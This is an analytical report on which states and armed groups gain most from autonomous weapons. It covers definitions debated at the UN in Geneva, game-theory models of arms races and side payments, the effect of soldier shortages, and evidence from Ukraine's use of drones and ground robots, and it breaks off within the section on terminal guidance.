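# Who gains most from autonomous weapons: states short of soldiers, weaker powers, armed groups and the prospects for restraint

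## What does it mean to say that some players gain more from autonomous weapons than others?

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and much of the public argument has been about whether it is legal and ethical to let a machine decide to kill, and who is responsible when the wrong person dies. Self-interest also matters, because a country that is running out of recruits, or one that faces a much larger neighbour, may have more use than a great power for a weapon that needs no soldier to operate it. If so, the states and armed groups with the most to gain from these weapons would also lose the most by renouncing them, and under a treaty with the same rules for everybody, some members would give up far more than others.

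Whether that is true depends on which weapons count as autonomous, and on what "gain" means.

### Autonomy, remote control and terminal guidance

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, which signals belong in the library and how close a match has to be, but nobody decides that the particular radar it dives on should be hit.

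With a remotely controlled weapon, a person decides on the attack. For example, a soldier who flies a small explosive quadcopter into a trench by live video is out of danger, but the drone still needs that soldier to steer it and decide on the attack.

Terminal guidance falls between the two and is easy to mistake for autonomy, but a person still chooses the target. A pilot marks a truck on the screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. The Lieber Institute analysis also treats target selection as the core of the definition of autonomy, so it excludes weapons that only deliver force to a target a human has picked and software that only advises a human on which target to pick.

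Diplomats have nearly settled where this line falls. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva adopted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines phrase by phrase. The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect and without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explained the hard cases by distinguishing between military staff choosing a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation, and giving the weapon a category and letting it find the members. A weapon that searches within a category is still autonomous, even though people chose the category.

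The word "capable" can be too broad, however. EJIL:Talk! points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, it might cover parts that are not weapons simply because they could contribute to an attack. Capability may still be the right test for a lawyer drafting a treaty, but it is the wrong one for weighing battlefield evidence. If a pilot flew a drone to its target, the attack is evidence about remote control, even if the drone could have hunted by itself.

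Autonomy may also be compatible with human control, which requires that a person makes the decision to use force, or can effectively supervise and stop it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, sets out the usual scale. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" can do nothing after switching the system on. A supervised autonomous weapon might therefore meet the requirement, provided the supervisor has the time and information to stop it. How much supervision is enough remains open. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record at the September session that it did not read the text's references to control as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

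These distinctions determine how much of the "drone war" counts as evidence about who gains from autonomy. Creutz lists the advantages that states developing the weapons claim for them: they save soldiers' lives, free up manpower, process data faster than people can, keep working when jamming cuts communications and, arguably, hit more accurately. Only some of these advantages require autonomy. Remote control already keeps the soldier out of danger, and terminal guidance already deals with some of the jamming once a pilot has found a target. Autonomy might reduce the number of operators needed, increase speed, and allow weapons to search for targets where no signal gets through. A piloted drone that destroys a tank shows that drones are useful, but it is weak evidence of what a state would give up by keeping a person in the decision.

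Direct evidence is much scarcer. Creutz wrote in May 2026 that it was still unclear whether fully autonomous weapons had killed anyone on a battlefield. UN and other international reports often mention the alleged use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya in 2020, but Creutz found states and manufacturers unwilling to say whether such cases count as uses of fully autonomous weapons.

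### Two states with the same payoffs

Game theory can show how "gaining more" would affect an agreement. A payoff is how good an outcome is for a player, after counting all its military, political and moral drawbacks. In the example below, two states, A and B, can each either arm itself with autonomous weapons or restrain itself. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

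| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A arms** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 8 by arming, so A arms. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 3 by arming, so A still arms. B faces the same choice, so both states arm and get 3 each when they could have had 6 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither armed than that both did.

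The remedy is trust backed by enforcement. If inspectors could catch a state that arms, and a penalty then took 3 points from it, arming alone would bring 5 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 it would get if both held back. Both states have reason to agree to such a penalty, because it takes each of them from 3 to 6. Repeated dealings can also make restraint the better choice, without a court. If A says "I will hold back for as long as you do" and B arms anyway, B gets 8 once and then 3 each time after that, instead of a lasting 6. A state that cares enough about the future would do better to hold back.

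Many discussions of arms races start from two identical players like these. *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics* (Brecher, Niemi and Hill, 2016) was an early application of the idea to autonomous weapons. Its two combatants choose between full autonomy and human control. Both dislike full autonomy because humans might lose control of the machines, but the side that adopts it decides faster and can keep fighting when its communications fail. Fear of a decisive defeat therefore pushes both to adopt it.

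The article wrongly blames the dilemma on imperfect information, an error that matters for remedies. It suggests that players who know each other's options and knowledge are much more likely to cooperate, but in the table above both states know everything and still arm. Information alone would be enough only if each state preferred mutual restraint to being the only one armed, as it would if the two 8s in the table were 5s. Such a state arms purely out of fear, so proof that its rival is holding back removes its reason to arm. Some states may feel this way about autonomous weapons, but that is a claim about their payoffs and needs evidence.

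### When one state gains more

In the next case, A is as it was, but autonomous weapons are worth 4 points more to B, whether or not A has them too. B might be short of soldiers, for instance.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 12 |
| **A arms** | 8, 1 | 3, 7 |

Both states still arm, so an observer would see the same behaviour as before. But B is now in deadlock, meaning that it prefers both states arming, which gives it 7, to neither arming, which gives it 6.

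The remedies for the prisoner's dilemma now fail. A cannot deter B by threatening to arm in response, because B prefers that outcome to the treaty. A penalty would change B's choice only if it took away more than 6 points, and B has no reason to accept a penalty that would leave it worse off. Inspections do not help either, because B would reject the treaty even if it were sure that A would comply.

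B might accept mutual restraint in return for a side payment, meaning something of value, such as money, conventional arms or a security guarantee, that a state receives for joining. A has room to offer one because mutual restraint is worth 3 points more to A than mutual arming (6 against 3), while B needs only a little over 1 point to prefer it. If A gives B something that both value at 2 points, mutual restraint yields 4 for A and 8 for B, and both now prefer it to arming together. But B could still get 12 by arming alone, and A could still get 8, so the payment only turns the deadlock back into a prisoner's dilemma. Once they have agreed on the payment, the two states still need trust and enforcement. If B's extra gain had been larger, say 7 points, B would have needed more than A's whole benefit from restraint, and no payment from A alone could have been enough.

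Brecher and colleagues notice this problem but don't pursue it. After describing their two combatants, they add that America's adversaries have a different code of ethics and worry less about the dangers of autonomy, and they rightly say that this alters the game. Yet they recommend that the United States acquire the weapons, partly because an American capability would persuade rivals to hold back. That might work on a rival in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would not sway one with B's payoffs.

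B can gain more from the weapons than A does and still agree to restraint, and the table shows two ways this can happen. The first is that B's extra gain may be too small. If the weapons were worth only 2 extra points to B, it would get 5 from mutual arming and 6 from mutual restraint, so it would still want the treaty. In this example, B prefers mutual arming only if the extra gain exceeds 3. Payoff asymmetry, which means that players differ in how much they gain from having these weapons or suffer from others having them, therefore need not lead to deadlock.

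It also matters which gain one measures. Suppose B enjoys its 4 extra points only while A has no such weapons, because A's own machines would cancel the advantage. Then B gets 12 from arming alone but only 3 when both arm, and it is back in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with a stronger temptation to cheat. A weapon's success against an enemy who lacks it is therefore poor evidence of deadlock. Deadlock depends on how B fares when both sides have the weapon, and a small state with a rich and populous enemy could fare badly.

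### Where the bargaining happens, and the claim to test

States have looked for an agreement mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe it as a 1981 framework treaty that applies two general rules of war to particular weapons: the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Its protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The UN disarmament office's list, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), gives it 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair of the September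 talks reminds delegates that their report is "what we collectively can agree to". He had just cut a paragraph because some delegates would not accept the word "shall" and a softer word risked weakening existing duties. A party can also use the consensus rule to obstruct procedure. In November 2024, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally. Two years later, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russian objections turned a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument into a decision to "elaborate" one. A state in B's position therefore does not have to be a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement others have joined, because it can take part in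 the CCW talks and withhold its consent there.

The claim that unequal gain is an obstacle to a ban has two parts. The first is that states short of soldiers, weaker powers and armed groups gain more from autonomous weapons than great powers do. The second is that this inequality makes universal restraint unachievable. Universal restraint means that every relevant state forgoes autonomous weapons or some agreed class of them.

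Either part could be true without the other. A soldier-short state might gain more and still prefer a world without these weapons, like B with its 2 extra points. Or universal restraint might be out of reach for a different reason, that the great powers do not want it. Creutz takes roughly this view, describing the states most reluctant to accept limits as great powers competing for military advantage and status. If that is right, offering weaker states incentives to accept limits would leave the main obstacle in place. Armed groups raise a further difficulty because they have no seat in Geneva and cannot sign a treaty there, yet a state that fights one has to reckon with its weapons. And with well over a hundred states instead of two, the value of restraint to each state depends on how many others join in, which a four-cell table cannot show.

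## Why would a state short of soldiers value autonomy more, and when does its stronger enemy gain more still?

A state short of soldiers has a reason to want weapons that need fewer of them. How much it benefits depends on how far the weapons actually reduce the number of people it needs, what they require instead, and how its enemy uses the same technology.

### Replacing soldiers and operators

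In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) compares an army to a factory that combines labour and equipment to produce security. Tanks can replace some infantry, but each fights badly without the other, so each extra unit of one adds less if the other stays the same. By that logic, an extra soldier is worth most to the army with the fewest. Civilian employers adopt machines where capital is abundant and workers are scarce, and Gartzke thinks armies do the same wherever the technology allows.

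In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) suggests that autonomy should appeal to Australia, Canada and many European states, which have money but small populations or expensive labour, and which struggle to recruit. Horowitz also includes Israel, calling it a classic example of an economy with more capital than labour. In a column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018), Barsade and Horowitz add Singapore, which had about 5.6 million people and might therefore be quicker than a populous country to let AI take over some military jobs, such as those in logistics.

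All of these countries are rich. A poor state that runs out of soldiers wants the machines just as much but may be unable to pay for them. Gartzke points out that people still do most unskilled civilian work because they cost less than the robots that might replace them. A government that can conscript people cheaply has the same reason to use them instead of machines, at least until it runs out of people to conscript.

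A remotely controlled weapon still takes up a soldier's time, but autonomy could let one person run several weapons. An army whose pilots fly one drone each needs 1,000 pilots to keep 1,000 drones in the air. If better software let each pilot supervise five, the army would need only 200 pilots, and the other 800 could do something else.

| Drones per operator | Operators for 1,000 drones | Operators freed |
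|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 200 | 800 |
| 10 | 100 | 900 |
| No operator | 0 | 1,000 |

Those 800 people are most valuable to an army short of soldiers, which could use them to hold positions it would otherwise lose. An army with a full front line might add them to its reserves. But the number of people freed is proportional to the size of the force, so an enemy with 5,000 pilots and the same software frees 4,000 of them, though each is worth less to it than to the smaller army.

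Most of the saving in personnel also comes while humans still supervise the weapons. Going from one drone per pilot to five frees 800 people, and removing the supervisors frees only 200 more. A treaty that banned only unsupervised autonomous weapons might therefore disadvantage a state short of soldiers much less than a complete ban would. This holds only if one person can watch five weapons and stop any of them in time, which is doubtful if they all find targets at once.

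Pilots are also only part of the crew. If each drone needed one pilot and two more people to carry, arm and repair it, 1,000 drones would need 3,000 people. Letting each pilot supervise five drones would cut the number of pilots by 80%, but the total would fall only 27%, to 2,200.

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates two rival nations and includes the number of operators their weapons need. The initially stronger nation keeps stricter human control, which the model represents as more operators per weapon and longer training. The weaker one starts with a smaller economy that grows faster. About 40% of the 5,000 runs produced an arms race, meaning that at least one nation's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. In 74% of those races, the initially weaker nation had the more effective autonomous fleet after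 30 years.

The simulation suggests that the need for operators can outweigh a head start, but the modellers partly built this result in. They gave the weaker nation faster growth as well as fewer operators per weapon, and the operator numbers are estimates. The weaker nation is also not necessarily short of people, since the model only has it assign fewer of them to each weapon. A limit on autonomy need not hurt the weaker side. When Wilmes and van Waas capped autonomy for both nations at a level where a system acts only after a person approves, the weaker nation won 88% of the races, because the stronger one could no longer make up for smaller numbers with better machines.

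### Jamming, training and casualties

When an enemy jams the radio link, the attacker can lose the pilot's time as well as the drone. If jamming stopped six drones in every ten, 1,000 pilots would achieve only what 400 could without it. Terminal guidance prevents some of these losses, but full autonomy matters most where no signal gets through. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, give the example of submarines, which are difficult or impossible to operate remotely because seawater blocks signals. How much a state gains from protection against jamming depends on how good its enemy's jammers are. A great power fighting far from home also relies on radio links, so it needs this protection too.

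Easier training helps most when losses are high. Suppose pilots train for three months and then serve for only three months before they are killed, injured or exhausted. Half of all pilots are then in training at any moment. If a more autonomous weapon took two weeks to learn, only about one in seven would be. In an army whose pilots serve three years, three months of training occupies only one pilot in thirteen, so shortening it would free far fewer pilots.

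However, autonomy may not reduce the total amount of training. Horowitz expects armed forces to need people who understand algorithms and can test whether AI systems are reliable. Gartzke goes further in slides for a talk, posted by NSI (2020), where he says that mechanisation increases the brainwork that war requires. If that is right, an army would swap many briefly trained pilots for fewer engineers with years of education. That would suit a country short of recruits only if it had good universities.

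Losing 1,000 soldiers means losing one person in 10,000 in a country of 10 million, but one in 100,000 in a country of 100 million, so the smaller country suffers the greater demographic loss. The political effect of those deaths, though, depends on what people are fighting for. Gartzke argues that insurgents defending their homeland will accept losses that a distant power with less at stake will not, and gives the example of the American withdrawal from Mogadishu after 18 American deaths. By this reasoning, the great power benefits more politically from keeping its soldiers off the battlefield. Remote control already gives both sides much of that benefit.

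### Fighting for survival

A state that may not survive the war has less reason to worry about what autonomous weapons will do in ten years. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a state that broke its promise to hold back gained 2 points immediately and lost 3 in each later round. Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice only if the state values each round at least 40% as much as the one before it. A government at peace probably meets that condition easily, but one that expects to lose its capital by winter may not.

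In the model in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), states can use the weapons they build, so a state that holds back while its rival arms can be conquered and left unable to retaliate. This is a problem for the usual argument for cooperation over time, which assumes that both players will still be there to punish cheating in the next round. In the model, agreements cannot keep arms below the level at which neither side could win by secretly building a little more. A promise to respond later is therefore worth least to the state most likely to be conquered.

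This makes a frontline state, one that directly faces a stronger power it thinks might attack, more willing to accept risks such as accidents or the spread of the weapons to armed groups. But that willingness isn't evidence that the weapons would improve the state's chances. A desperate government might adopt a weapon that helps for six months but leaves the country worse off once the enemy has copied it on a larger scale.

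### What autonomous weapons need instead

Autonomous weapons reduce the need for pilots but require engineers to write and update the software, maintainers, chips and data. The chips may be the easiest of these for a small state to obtain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at the V-Bat, a drone from the American company Shield AI that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its computing module performs 100 trillion operations per second, and the United States restricted exports only of chips above 4,800 trillion. Developing the software takes far more computing power than running it, as Horowitz points out, but that work can be done elsewhere.

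A state that can buy chips may still not control their supply. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that only the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to everything AI requires. Interference with supply had a large effect in another version of the simulation by Wilmes and van Waas, in which the stronger nation obstructed its rival's funding, skilled staff and components. Arms races fell from 40% of runs to 10%, and the stronger nation won 87% of those that remained. The simulation left out the policy's costs and its chance of failing, so the result probably overstates how well it would work.

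Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality and scope of military datasets to limit autonomous weapons more than code or hardware. A small state at war has an advantage in data over a rich one at peace because it collects examples of real targets every day.

Developing software costs less per weapon for states that buy more weapons. If guidance software cost $100 million to develop, it would add $10,000 to the price of each weapon for a state that bought 10,000, but only $500 for a state that bought 200,000. A small state can avoid this expense by buying the software from a larger producer or getting it from an ally, but it then depends on them for updates.

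### The argument that autonomy favours the strong

Gartzke makes the broadest opposing argument. If machines do the fighting and other machines build them, military power depends more on factories than on the number of people who can serve. A small population then matters less, which helps a small, rich state. But many states short of soldiers face an enemy with more factories as well as more people. Such an enemy can buy more machines, replace them faster and absorb more failures, and the number of citizens it is willing to lose no longer limits it.

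Lower costs of fighting could also lead strong states into wars they would previously have avoided. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, start from the condition that a state is willing to fight if its probability of winning, multiplied by the value of what it wins, exceeds its costs. Suppose a powerful state has a 90% chance of winning something it values at 10. Fighting is worth 9 before costs, so a war that costs 12 is not worthwhile. If machines cut the cost to 5, the state comes out 4 ahead and is willing to fight over the same dispute. Its threats also become more believable, since the target can see how little it would cost to carry them out. The target may then give in without a war, in which case the stronger state benefits from the weapons without using them.

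In Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Amy Zegart describes the costs to a coercing state as "vanishingly low" when it has armed drones and its target does not. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise argued in 2024 that a force consisting mainly of autonomous weapons would make invasion politically easier, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die.

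The weaker state also loses a way of defending itself. Weak states and insurgents have often survived by killing more soldiers than the enemy was willing to lose, and they can't do this if the enemy sends only machines. Occupation is the most worrying example, because suppressing a hostile population takes a great many soldiers. Gartzke thinks this need for soldiers helped to end European colonialism and make conquest unattractive. Cheap ground robots that could patrol streets would reduce the number of soldiers needed. A small country whose last defence is that occupying it would take too many soldiers would then be much less safe, even if it had excellent autonomous weapons of its own.

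This case has two weaknesses. First, much of its evidence concerns remote control. Sterbenz and Trager note that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, but people flew those drones and decided on the attacks. The strikes show that keeping soldiers out of danger makes intervention easier, but a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow states to do this with remotely flown drones.

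The argument also often assumes that the opponent lacks comparable weapons. Zegart states this assumption explicitly, and Sterbenz and Trager focus on a challenger that has autonomous weapons and a target that has none. They expect little to change when the target can still seriously damage the challenger's own society, because the challenger would suffer that damage however cheap its machines were. Zegart also expects states to respond to drones by developing countermeasures.

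A state under attack that has a capable military can make the war expensive with quite simple weapons. According to Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, the United Arab Emirates reportedly faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days of Iranian retaliation in 2026. Horowitz and Kahn's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* calls the use of cheap drones in large numbers "precise mass" and expects it to become a regular feature of war. The Hoover Institution describes a dispute between analysts who think such drones transform security and others who think they only copy what advanced militaries already have. It concludes from the war in Ukraine that cheap weapons can inflict significant losses on superior forces, provided that an army can field, replace and adapt them quickly.

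This is good evidence against the idea that only rich states benefit from new weapons, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because a cheap drone that flies to coordinates a person has chosen is not an autonomous weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Iran's approach is not particularly new, since Algerian fighters used an asymmetric strategy against France in the 1950s. But access to the equipment has changed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that many countries and some armed groups can now carry out simple precision strikes, and that this could shift the military balance.

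Whether the same will happen with autonomy depends partly on how it spreads. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that if military AI relied mainly on commercial technology, many states could copy it and no state would keep a lead for long. If it relied on specialised military research, it would spread slowly and mostly benefit the leading powers. Even then, money alone would not decide who gained most, because an army may also have to reorganise itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. A rich army that uses autonomous weapons only to support its existing tanks and jets might gain less from them than a poorer army that has to rethink how it fights.

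### A model of relative strength

Both arguments can be right about different pairs of opponents, and a simple model shows which. In the model, a side's strength is its number of soldiers plus its machines, with each machine counted as the number of soldiers it is worth. A side's share is its strength divided by the two sides' total. If the weaker side has 100 soldiers and its enemy has 300, the weaker side's share is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

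The table shows how that share changes in two cases. In the first, the weaker side can add machines worth 100 soldiers and its enemy machines worth 150. In the second, the weaker side can add only 50 soldiers' worth and its enemy 300.

| Weaker side's share | It can add 100, enemy 150 | It can add 50, enemy 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 25% | 25% |
| Only the weaker side arms | 40% | 33% |
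| Only the enemy arms | 18% | 14% |
| Both arm | 31% | 20% |

In both cases, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. In the first case, the weaker side ends up with a 31% share, so it prefers an arms race to mutual restraint even though its enemy builds more machines. In the second case, it ends up with 20% and would have been better off if neither side had armed. An observer who saw only the weaker side's programme might think the weapons had been a great success, because its share would have risen from 25% to 33% if it alone had armed.

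**Mutual arming helps the weaker side only if the ratio of machines is more favourable to it than the ratio of soldiers.** Let S and M be the weaker side's soldiers and machines, and T and N the enemy's. The weaker side gains if (S + M)/(T + N) is greater than S/T, which simplifies to M/N > S/T. With one soldier for every three of the enemy's, it needs more than one machine for every three of the enemy's. It has two for every three in the first case, but only one for every six in the second.

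The rule concerns the direction of change, so it holds even if a side's share doesn't equal its chance of winning. Fearon uses a formula in which the odds of victory are the ratio of forces raised to some power, and a higher power makes an advantage in numbers more decisive. If the power is 2, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 10% to 16% in the first case and falls from 10% to 6% in the second.

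Even a small change in share could also decide whether a country survives. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, an attack succeeds once the attacker has some fixed multiple of the defender's forces, say three times as many. An enemy with 300 soldiers against 100 is at that threshold. After both sides arm in the first case, the defender's share rises by about six points, which cuts the enemy's advantage to 2.25 to 1, and an attack would fail. In the second case, the enemy's advantage rises to 4 to 1.

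In the model, "soldiers" should include everything that a treaty would leave in place, including piloted drones and terminal guidance, while "machines" should include only what autonomy adds, minus the engineers and maintainers it requires. Counting this way usually makes the effect of autonomy smaller. If autonomous drones do the work of 100 soldiers, and the same drones under remote control could do the work of 70, autonomy adds the work of 30, and a ban would remove only that.

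Simple addition also assumes that soldiers and machines can fully replace each other. If machines cannot hold ground without infantry, the weaker side's shortage of soldiers will limit what it gains from them. An enemy with 300 machines may also gain little from the last hundred because it lacks good targets or enough maintenance crews. The counts in the rule should therefore reflect what the weapons can do at the front, which may differ considerably from the number a factory delivers.

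### Which states the rule favours

States short of soldiers do not always gain more from autonomy. When both sides arm, such a state gains if it compares better with its enemy in useful autonomous weapons that each can put into the same war than it does in soldiers. A small, rich country facing a large, poor one will probably compare much better in machines, so it gains. A small country whose enemy is both populous and industrial may compare worse in machines than in soldiers, and then autonomy weakens its position.

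Allies can change that comparison. Governments will often send weapons to a country they won't send soldiers to fight for, so a small state may be able to import machines even though it cannot import infantry. A great power may also have to keep many of its machines elsewhere. Both improve the weaker side's ratio, although relying on allies makes its gains depend on another country's politics.

The result also depends on how soon the enemy responds. In the second case, the weaker side has 33% of the total strength until its enemy responds, and 20% afterwards. If it cares about its average share over the whole war, the early advantage makes up for the later loss when the lead lasts at least three-eighths of the war, or nine months out of 24. A state that expects a short war could reasonably start an arms race that it would lose in a long one. If it thinks the enemy will arm in any case, it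 has no reason to hold back, since arming would give it 20% of the total strength instead of 14%.

### When both sides would prefer restraint

The two shares always add up to 100%, so whatever one side gains from mutual arming, the other loses. In the first case the weaker side rejects mutual restraint, and in the second the stronger side does. If relative strength were all that mattered, two opponents would never both prefer restraint, though both might be indifferent if the two ratios were exactly equal.

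Both sides can prefer restraint only if mutual arming also harms them both, and the harm to the side that gains share outweighs its gain. In the first case, the weaker side gains a little under 6 points of share. If mutual arming also did each side harm equivalent to losing 6 points, the weaker side would end up slightly below the 25 it gets from restraint, and the stronger side well below its 75. Each would still be tempted to arm, so they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, where inspections and penalties can help.

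Three such harms are plausible. Both sides may spend money on autonomous weapons and leave their relative strength almost unchanged. The weapons could also cause escalation. Sterbenz and Trager warn that autonomous systems could interact in unforeseen ways, as trading algorithms did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Finally, Gartzke expects that armies will turn to civilians when there are no enemy soldiers to attack. Destroying robots puts limited pressure on a government that can build more, so the losing side may go on fighting, and both sides may look for targets whose loss would hurt the enemy more.

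Both countries could also benefit. If their armies mostly destroyed each other's machines, each might lose fewer soldiers, which would make mutual arming more attractive and could leave neither wanting a treaty. Gartzke's argument suggests that additional civilian deaths would offset some of the soldiers' lives saved. How many more civilians would die is unknown, but the number could determine whether the two countries have anything to negotiate.

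Side payments make the requirement less strict. Suppose arming costs each side 4 points, which is less than the weaker side's gain. The weaker side gets about 27 from mutual arming and 25 from restraint, so it refuses restraint without a payment. The stronger side gets about 65 from mutual arming and 75 from restraint. It could give the weaker side something worth 3 points to both of them, and each would be better off than in an arms race. If arming cost neither side anything, the stronger side's loss would equal the weaker side's gain, and a payment could at best break even. Even a payment equal to the stronger side's whole loss would be too small if the weaker side valued its extra share more highly because its survival depended on it.

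## What does Ukraine's experience show?

Ukraine is short of soldiers, faces a larger enemy and uses very large numbers of uncrewed machines, so it should be a good test of whether such a state gains from autonomy. However, the data are poor because most figures come from the Ukrainian armed forces or companies that sell them equipment, and people who write about the war often call any drone "autonomous".

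### Too few soldiers

Some Ukrainian units are at only half strength, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press story from October. The armed forces officially have about 1 million people, but only a small fraction serve on the 1,250-kilometre front. Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) reported in February that front-line units were often at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some were at 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of the front, or about one soldier for every 400 to 800 metres.

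Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, including wounded veterans and others who cannot serve. Desertion and draft evasion add to the shortage of soldiers. Early in 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission and that about 2 million men were evading service. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at about 300,000, so the return of every absent soldier would fill two-thirds of it. In June, Fedorov introduced higher pay and fixed terms of service for infantry. Machines are therefore one of several remedies, and their value to Ukraine depends partly on how well the others work.

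Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Russia's numerical superiority "substantial", but neither government publishes a reliable count of its troops at the front.

### What the machines do

Ukraine's ground robots mostly do unglamorous work such as supply and evacuation. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that these missions increased every month, from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports 31,398 missions in October, though that figure may also include combat missions.

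Much of the growth in the first half of the year came from more units reporting. According to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units that reported robot missions rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Monthly missions also nearly doubled, to 14,059, so the average reporting unit logged about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. The additional units may have just received their first robots, or they may have already had robots and only begun to record their missions. They have a good reason to record them, because, as Farrell explains, each successful mission logged in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, earns a unit points to spend on equipment.

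Other figures are hard to reconcile. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that ground robots delivered nearly 300 tonnes of supplies to the army in October 2025 (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian drones strike 77,000 Russian targets in October*). But the 3rd Assault Brigade reports that three months later it alone delivered 300 tons by robot in one month (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Either deliveries grew extremely fast or the two counts measure different things.

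The purpose of these missions is clearer than their number. Russian first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and usually crashes into the target, have made the roads near the front too dangerous for trucks, so robots now cover the last few kilometres. Bidochko finds that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. She concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and do little to make the army more lethal. In one case she describes, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out alive. The army could hardly have accepted the loss of six human rescue teams to save him.

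Aerial drones do most of the uncrewed killing. Syrskyi said they hit 77,000 targets in October 2025. A year later, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, had counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in five days. The branch's commander said the count included only losses that Delta had verified. Neither number measures drones' share of all Russian losses, which would require counting losses to artillery, mines and rifles in the same way. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, gives a rough share for air defence, crediting interceptor drones with nearly 30% of aerial kills.

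The best-documented attacks with armed ground robots were remotely controlled. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and first-person-view drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without any infantry. According to CSIS, people steered all of them from a distance. In 2026, three aerial drones and two robots with machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that operators controlled all five machines. By November, Russian sources were reporting a single assault with 28 armed robots near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. This suggests that the attacks are getting larger, but it isn't evidence that the robots chose their own targets.

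### What terminal guidance adds

CSIS reports that drones steered by hand hit their targets about 10% to 20% of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation 70% to 80%. When a person has picked the target, this navigation is terminal guidance. The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. The manufacturers also had an interest in a large difference. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits only the upper end of the manual range. From 10%, it would be at least seven times.

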